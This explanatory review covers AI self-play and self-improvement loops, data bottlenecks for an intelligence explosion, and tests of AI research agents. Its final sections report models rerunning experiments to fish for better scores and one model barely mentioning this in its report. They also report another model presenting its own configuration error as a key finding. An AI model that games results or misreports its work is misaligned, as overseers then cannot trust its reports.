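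STP gives the model a second role, as a conjecturer. Given a proved theorem and a lemma from its proof, the conjecturer writes a related statement. For example, from the theorem that $1+x^2\le(1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, it proposed that $(1+x)^{2n}\ge 1+x^n$ for every whole number $n\ge1$. The prover then tries each conjecture 32 times. The conjecturer trains on those solved between one and eight times, provided the proof used the lemma. A filter removes conjectures that are long compared with their shortest proof, since these tend to be needlessly complicated. In the same test, the prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures.

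Such intermediate problems could greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of proving a hard theorem on each attempt, so it would need about a billion attempts. Now suppose that two easier theorems lead up to it, that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving the first, and that learning each proof gives it the same chance of proving the next. It would then need only about 3,000 attempts in all, but finding the two easier theorems is difficult.

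STP ran for 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures, 241 million attempted proofs and 51.3 billion tokens. It proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. Many of the other statements can't be proved, for example because the original ordinary-language problem left out an assumption. After checking 20 unproved statements by hand, Dong and Ma estimated that a perfect prover would score between 38.7% and 68.5%.

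According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures still tended to concentrate on a few topics, even when the starting theorems were varied. Dong and Ma had tried to prevent this by favouring conjectures similar to the unproved statements, so the human collection still determined the direction of the search.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied longer runs. They used 3,323 Lean problems and three copies of a proof-writing model with 7 billion weights. The Solver attempts the problems, and the Conjecturer writes an easier, related problem for each one still unsolved. The Guide, whose weights stay fixed, scores the new problems for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a second score that favors problems the Solver can solve, but not too easily.

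They removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | Solved the most problems, with a fitted long-run limit of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Fitted limit of 65.5%, and problems became long and convoluted |
| Conjecturer not trained | Did worse than both, because the Solver soon mastered its problems |
| Conjecturer not shown the unsolved problems, and no Guide | Did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

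Without the Guide, over 80% of the new problems eventually required a proof that "A or B" is true, compared with under 10% of the original problems. Such a problem can be hard just because the Solver has to work out which alternative to prove. The Solver trained on more problems than it did in the full system but solved fewer of the original ones. The Guide clearly prevented this drift, but it changed the fitted limit by only 1.6 points, and estimates of that limit varied by about 1.1 points.

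After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the full system had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a related model with 671 billion weights solved in four tries each. This doesn't mean the small model is better at mathematics in general, because it had about 1,600 tries at each problem and trained on its successes, and a problem counted as solved if any one try succeeded.

People also supplied more of the guidance than the term "self-guidance" suggests. The researchers read the generated problems during a long test run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 examples to teach the Guide the right output format. The fitted limit implies that about a third of the problems would remain unsolved however long the system ran, although some may be impossible to solve.

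In theory, self-play could go much further. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network that links related ones. If the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves along the links at random is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But this measure ignores how important the theorems are. Chen and Li acknowledge that real conjecturers drift towards artificially complex statements, and propose steering them towards more diverse ones.

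### Programs instead of proofs

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model sets itself three kinds of programming task. For a program that doubles a number, it might have to predict the output for the input 3, find an input that gives 6, or write the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. The checker is the programming language Python, which runs the program to establish the correct answer. The model gets no reward for setting a task it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so setting a task it solves in one of eight tries gives a reward of 7/8.

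The loop started from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. The table shows the average of each model's coding and mathematics scores on outside benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
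| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model beat the best comparable model trained on human problems, which used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. The smallest model seemed to stop improving on tasks like those it set itself after about 200 training steps, while the two larger Coder models were still improving.

These models had all learned from human text, so the self-play loop may partly have drawn out abilities they already had. The loop raised the average score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights from 39.8 to 46.8. Alibaba's own version of that model, trained to follow instructions, scored 46.7. Most of the gain also didn't depend on the model learning to set better problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve tasks, its score was 1.4 points lower than when it was trained to do both.

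Running a program gives its output for one input but doesn't prove that the program works for every input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* therefore used formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification. Self-play with this stricter checker improved first-try success on three benchmarks.

### How loops fail despite a checker

A checker can grade answers, and it can also filter the problems used for training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these uses in a loop similar to Absolute Zero. A model with 4 billion weights wrote programs and predicted their output. When the filter was on, it accepted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The model's accuracy before self-play was about 14%.

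| Filter on problems | How answers earn reward | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Match the program's real output | 71% |
| Yes | Agree with the model's other answers | 67% |
| No | Match the program's real output | Under 1% |
| No | Agree with the model's other answers | Under 1% |

Filtering the problems mattered far more than checking the answers. Without a filter, the model wrote programs whose output changed from run to run, so there was no fixed answer to check against. When the model was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In a simpler language where every valid program has exactly one output, checking the answers prevented collapse without a filter, but accuracy stayed near its starting level.

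The strict filter kept training stable, but even with checked answers the model stopped improving after about 440 steps. It learned quickly for about the first 160, then more slowly by practising old problems. Late in training with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of newly written problems were suitable. Loosening the filter didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

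A model's performance can also collapse when people wrote the problems. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on a set of competitive-programming tasks, rewarding programs that passed an automatic grader. The share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, though the tasks and grader stayed the same. In Lin's account, training first strengthens useful habits, then narrows the model to a few brittle patterns and overwrites its broader programming skills.

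That curve comes from a single run, but Lin also found the rise and fall in repeated, shorter experiments, each with ten stages of 20 steps. These runs used REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Switching to GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same problem, raised average accuracy at the end from 11.8% to 20.7%. Accuracy still typically fell about 17 points from a stage's peak to its end with both methods. Stopping each stage near its expected peak fixed part of the problem, raising REINFORCE's average accuracy at the end to 22.2%.

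Narrowing in a model's answers is especially harmful when its successes determine which problems it gets next. When Bailey and colleagues used another training method, CISPO, their Solver soon gave nearly the same answer on every try, so it solved each problem either always or never. The Conjecturer earned no reward in either case and stopped learning.

### New ability, or better use of old ability?

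AlphaZero and Minimo started with random weights, so training must have created their skills. It is less clear how much further training adds to pre-trained language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mainly makes models more reliable at what they could already do. It compared models before and after such training by how often they solved a problem at least once in $k$ tries. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the original models did better when $k$ was large.

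Training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of tries and problem B on 2%, and after training it solves A on 90% and B on none. With one try per problem, the average rises from 11% to 45%. With 200 tries, the original model almost always solves A and has a 98% chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B. The paper also found that the original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could add new lines of reasoning.

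Results from STP point the other way. They come from miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems for proof-writing models:

| Model | Solved within 128 tries | Solved within 3,200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 54.9% |
| After STP | 61.2% | 65.0% |

The original model doesn't catch up here with more tries, and STP's lead grows slightly, from 10.8 points to 11.7. Part of this lead may come from extra human material in STP's final training, which included proofs from a human-written library and problems from miniF2F's validation set. Without self-play on the validation problems, and with some other differences in training, the lead was smaller (6.8 and 7.8 points) but still didn't shrink with more tries. The original model might catch up after many more than 3,200 tries.

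Bailey and colleagues' results also favour self-set problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of their problems in 4 million attempts, whereas the guided system solved almost 10% of these in 8 million. The comparison is biased towards the guided system, because the researchers chose problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed and gave the guided system more attempts. But the guided system made progress on them from the start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its original abilities.

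Part of the dispute is about what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives almost every proof some probability, so "the model could already produce it" is nearly always true if the number of tries is unlimited. But if training reduces the expected number of tries from a billion to ten, a proof that was practically impossible to find becomes easy to find. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that training on a fixed set of problems often reduces the range of solutions a model finds. In formal mathematics, adding well-chosen intermediate problems seems to counteract this.

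Pre-trained models can help discover new knowledge when they are used to search over programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024) describes FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. The model then receives the best programs as examples to improve on. One program built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each side, so that no three points lie in a line (counting lines that wrap around the edges). The largest previously known set had 496 points. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later system of this kind found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known fast method from 1969 needs.

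No human text contained these results, so the models can't have copied them. The results are strong evidence that search combined with reliable checking can produce new knowledge. But the models were first trained on human data, and people had already stated both problems and recognised their importance. The language models' weights also stayed fixed during the search, so the models learned nothing lasting from their discoveries.

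A loop also requires that discoveries make the next model better, and STP gives some direct evidence that they do. Scores on two outside benchmarks rose by about 2 to 3 points when the final training included proofs of STP's own conjectures as well as proofs of LeanWorkbook statements.

### Do the skills carry over to tasks without a checker?

Self-play with a checker can produce general ability only if the skills transfer to tasks that no procedure can check, such as writing a good history or giving sound advice. Absolute Zero has the best measured transfer among these systems. Practice with programs raised the 7-billion-parameter Coder model's average mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1. Two models that started from the same point and trained on 22,000 curated coding problems reached only 27.5 and 28.5.

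That is a large difference, but mathematics problems also have checkable answers, and tracing a program step by step is good practice for calculation. Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks covered only coding and mathematics. Dong and Ma tested only formal proofs, as did Bailey and colleagues. R-Zero's gains on general reasoning tests also came from questions with definite answers. None of these results measures transfer to tasks without a checker.

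Transfer can fail even between closely related tasks. In Lin's experiments, improvement on the training problems didn't carry over to harder programming problems or to problems in languages other than English, whichever training method Lin used.

Another option is to train directly on tasks with less reliable checks. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's own unaided judgement. They find that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with more reliable feedback, and that self-training degrades where answers can't be checked. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people routinely learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their solutions imperfectly. They suggest that learned checkers for proofs in ordinary language may already be good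 enough for their method, but they haven't tested this.

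## What must still come from outside the loop?

In self-play, people supply the rules, the checker and usually the problems. A loop that ran without people may lack four things: contingent facts, correction of its errors, goals that determine which structure is worth learning, and enough computing power to search. Whether more computation can make up for something missing depends on the field.

### A theorem and a drug

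Suppose one system wants to prove a theorem in arithmetic, and another wants to know whether a new drug helps patients.

The theorem requires no contingent facts. If it follows from the axioms, a program that lists every possible proof in order of length will eventually reach a correct one. The drug's effect depends on facts about human bodies that nobody may have recorded. Say that 50% of patients recover without the drug, and the question is whether it raises this to 60%. If it does, each treated patient provides on average

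$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.029\text{ bits}$$

of evidence for the effect. Moving from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes about ten bits, and therefore about 340 patients. No analysis can get more from the same recovery records. More computation might suggest a better measurement, such as a blood marker that responds within days, or rule out bad drugs before the trial. But somebody still has to treat patients and see what happens.

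Computation can correct errors in a proof, because a proof checker is a program, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. A medical system can also catch some of its own errors, for instance by recalculating a dose. But if it contains the false claim that a drug is harmless to the liver, and this is consistent with the rest of its information, recalculating won't reveal the error, while a patient's blood test might.

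Goals must also come from outside the loop, in both mathematics and medicine. Arithmetic has endless theorems that interest nobody, as Minimo's conjectures illustrated, and a drug may lengthen life while making it more painful. A system can calculate the consequences of each option, but not which ones people would prefer. It could ask them, but their answers are also facts it can't derive by calculation, and somebody has to decide that those answers should guide its goals.

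Computing power limits which consequences a system can work out, although it isn't itself information. If each step of a proof allows ten choices, there are $10^{30}$ possible proofs of 30 steps. A model that narrows each step to two choices leaves about a billion. Learning can therefore save a lot of computation, provided the right choice is one of the two at every step. But extra processors don't make the patients in the drug trial recover faster.

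### Found and generated data

A system generates data when it calculates them, and finds data when it records them from the world or collects records that people made. The results of AlphaZero's chess games are generated, even though the program gets corrective feedback from the rules of chess. In a medical trial, data on a patient's recovery are found, even if an AI system designed the trial and chose the dose.

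*OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, a newsletter report by Linford (2026), describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 generated protein designs and a laboratory tested which ones worked. Of 322 lab-made proteins, 35 attached to their targets. For a system that knew only the overall success rate, each test would supply about half a bit of information, and all 322 about 160 bits. That is roughly the information in one long sentence of English, but the model couldn't have obtained it by generating more designs.

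Binding follows from the laws of physics, so a sufficiently accurate simulation could in principle predict it. An experiment can therefore save computation as well as supply facts.

### Learning by acting

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn mostly from experience. They use "experience" to mean data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They argue that any fixed method of producing artificial data will fall behind as the learner improves, whereas an agent's experience changes with its abilities.

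AlphaProof learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This is strong evidence that experience can greatly extend a small stock of human data. But proof checking is computation, so AlphaProof's success doesn't show how quickly an agent can learn facts about patients.

Silver and Sutton want agents to act in the real world over months or years, with rewards based on the consequences of their actions instead of an expert's opinion of those actions beforehand. For example, a report from someone who has eaten a cake is better evidence of its taste than an expert's opinion of the recipe. An agent helping someone get fit could learn from that person's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would set the goal and report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust how it combined the measurements.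 A little human guidance might then direct a lot of independent learning.

Silver and Sutton warn that without contact with the world, an agent will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago by Newton's laws. They argue that people moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against reality. This argument is persuasive about testing theories, but less so about inventing them. Einstein reached general relativity largely by trying to reconcile existing theories, and astronomers later tested its prediction about starlight. A system with no new data might also find a better theory of old observations, but it would need new observations to rule out rival theories that fit the old ones equally well.

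They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulated games but did not go on to solve open-ended real problems. They think agents that can use computers and reason in language are now ready to do so.

Acting also creates a problem, because an agent's choices determine which of its predictions matter. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyses this for a predictor that has finished training. Suppose it learned from doctors' records in which one patient in 1,000 had a rare disease, revealed by a blood test, and one patient in 100 was given a certain drug, regardless of disease. Only one record in 100,000 shows what the drug does for this disease. If the model predicts that the drug will cure 90% of these patients when it cures 50%, the mistake adds about 0.74 bits of loss on each such record but only 0.000007 bits per record on average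 across all the records, so training does little to correct it.

Now the model starts choosing treatments. It gives the drug to everyone with the disease because it predicts a cure, so a situation that was almost absent from its training data becomes routine.

Let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which the agent's behaviour makes any situation more common than it was in training. Li and Teng's bound for a passive predictor, of order $K+\eta\,2^K$, then becomes

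$$K+\kappa\,\eta\,2^K.$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $K=10$, the last term is about 10 if the agent behaves as in its training data, and about 1,000 if $\kappa=100$. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments allow errors of this order. But the two kinds of rarity multiply fully only if the agent's earlier observations have already identified the environment, as the blood test identifies the disease.

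If a model that overestimates a drug keeps learning, it will soon discover its mistake by giving the drug, but excessive pessimism can last much longer. Suppose the standard treatment cures 50% of patients and a new drug cures 90%, but the model expects the new drug to cure only 10%. It always chooses the standard treatment and predicts the results as well as anyone could, but never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate of the new drug. With that drug, 40 more of every 100 patients could have recovered. An agent that judged itself only by how well it compressed its own experience would not detect this error. Suwandi uses the same figures to show that a predictor can have no excess loss on the data it gathers and still lead to bad decisions.

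The analysis also gives a reason for optimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the expected reward of any course of action is at most

$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of entering a situation that the agent has made more than $c$ times as common as it was in training. With $\eta=0.0001$, $c=100$ and $\delta=0.02$, the error is at most 0.08. An agent can therefore plan reasonably well without experience of every situation, as long as it rarely enters those its data hardly cover.

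Silver and Sutton propose that agents plan with a world model, which predicts the consequences of their actions. Planning inside the model is fast because it needs no new observations. But choosing the plan with the best predicted result also favours plans whose results the model overestimates, and the agent needs real trials to find out which those are.

### Systems that keep inventing problems

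Jeff Clune, one of the researchers Jiang credited with early forms of the loop, proposed a more ambitious approach in *AI-GAs* (2019). Researchers would build an "AI-generating algorithm" to search for better network architectures, learning algorithms and learning environments, rather than designing intelligent systems piece by piece themselves.

POET, a system that Clune helped develop, does the last of these on a small scale. It invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard, and trains a walker on each. It also tries walkers from one course on the others. Some courses were too hard for walkers trained only on them, but walkers that had first learned on other courses solved them.

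Clune points out that evolution produced general intelligence by a process of this kind, which shows that such a process can work. But evolution took billions of years, and the physical world tested every organism, so it is a precedent for a loop in constant contact with the world rather than a closed one.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define more exactly what such a system should produce. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be an observer's expected loss on the system's $T$-th product after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both:

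- **Novel.** For a fixed $t$, later products eventually become harder to predict, so $\ell(t,T)$ keeps reaching higher values as $T$ grows.
- **Learnable.** For a fixed $T$, seeing more of the earlier products makes that one easier to predict, so $\ell(t,T)$ falls as $t$ grows.

Suppose an observer who has seen ten products would need 5 bits to encode the 20th and 9 bits to encode the 100th, but only 3 bits for the 100th after seeing 90. This case meets the novelty condition because later products are harder to predict from the same history, and the learnability condition because a longer history makes them easier to predict. Coin flips are not learnable, and a string that alternates forever is not novel. The definition resembles Schmidhuber's compression progress but also requires that the supply of novel, learnable products never run out.

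Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman system would have to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps making discoveries that are new to people but that people can learn from. This is plausible, but it is almost true by definition, and it doesn't imply that an open-ended system will be generally capable. For example, a program might forever invent new puzzles that people can learn from without learning anything about medicine.

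Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from them. Choosing an observer and a loss function is therefore one way to set a goal. Hughes and colleagues suggest combining open-ended search with large models pre-trained on human data, which already reflect much of what people find interesting. That makes the proposal more practical, but it also means the goals come from people.

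### Could a shortage of data stop an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would slow this process but not stop it from accelerating. Better software lets AI systems reach the same ability with less data and computation, so in Forethought's view progress doesn't depend on an ever-growing supply of data.

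Data quality is a harder problem. Today, developers can improve it by collecting examples from human experts. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training data. Once AI systems are better than any human expert, they will have to make better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by setting hard problems whose answers they can check.

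New research methods create what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs that use it. A technique that an AI system invents will have no such literature. The system could write a paper about it, but current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. They may therefore match human researchers on techniques they learned from people but fall behind on their own inventions.

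When little has been written about a new technique, a system could write its own literature. EntiGraph gives some support for this, since a model learned much more from a small set of books after another model had written about the connections between their ideas. But people who understood the subjects had written those books. A system writing about a new technique may be wrong about how it works, and running experiments may be the only way to find out. AI research has an advantage over medicine here, because many of its experiments need only computers.

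Forethought's case for continued acceleration relies on the delay being about the same at every stage. The figures below are invented, and show how many months each of four successive advances might take:

| Effect of the data shortage | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Each advance takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| The same delay at first, but the multiplier doubles each time | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

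Progress still accelerates in the second row, but not in the third. Forethought expects the first kind of delay because every new technique lacks a human literature and better learning methods would eventually remove the problem. It thinks data shortages are unlikely to more than double the length of the explosion. This is a reasoned guess, because nobody has measured how the delay changes as research moves further from what people have written.

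Forethought is more worried about computing power. Some new methods work well only in larger training runs, so progress might be much slower if computing power stopped growing. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly block an explosion driven by software alone. It also thinks data shortages could significantly delay the point at which AI first automates AI research.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects longer delays. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he argues that AI research relies on many skills that people have never written down, from judging which experiments are promising to making chips. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, collecting enough recordings and learning to use them would take months or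 longer. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says experts are also scarce. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, for example, the company needs specialists in such attacks, and few exist.

The main disagreement is about how much real data a much better learning algorithm would need. Forethought accepts that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but points out that the same algorithm can learn both games. Likewise, the transformer was first designed for text and now handles images and sound. Forethought expects AI systems to develop an efficient algorithm on digital tasks and then apply it to physical ones. If 1,000 people in one job recorded their work for four months, the systems would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

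The examples show that algorithms can transfer, but AlphaZero had to play millions of new games to learn Go, and a transformer needs images before it can recognise them. A better algorithm could reduce the need for new data without eliminating it. Forethought also argues that human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna and turned out to work for string theory. That transfer went from the physical world to abstract problems, while an AI system trained on digital tasks would have to go the other way. Forethought responds that developers can test candidate algorithms on some real tasks and keep those that transfer, which is a sensible plan that relies on outside correction.

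A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars have needed. That is encouraging, but the teenager also draws on many years of watching objects move and people react.

Both sides mostly accept that some experiments can't be hurried. According to Transformer, an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Enrolling thousands of patients at once wouldn't make any of them age faster. An early sign of ageing would shorten the wait, but only after researchers had established that it was reliable.

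### Do AI systems now produce new research?

AI systems already do a good deal of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they still do poorly. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

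*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The speedup is large, but people had chosen the task in both cases, so the results don't show whether the models can find new ideas.

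Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested that more directly. They gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and asked them to invent a method for improving an already trained model. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, which has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous count, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Even this smaller improvement seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

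Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its report. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training also failed to match it, so carrying out an idea was difficult too. The test covers only one invention, and a published success is a demanding standard because many human projects also fail. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those from a year earlier.

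Results are better when something outside the model quickly identifies good ideas, as with FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the protein tests. In open-ended research, a model also has to recognise when its own experiment has gone wrong. In one test in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Repeating the runs with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake without any new facts about the world. If a loop added that report to its training data, the next model would learn a false result.

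Across all the tasks, the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, met an average of 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for its employees. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).
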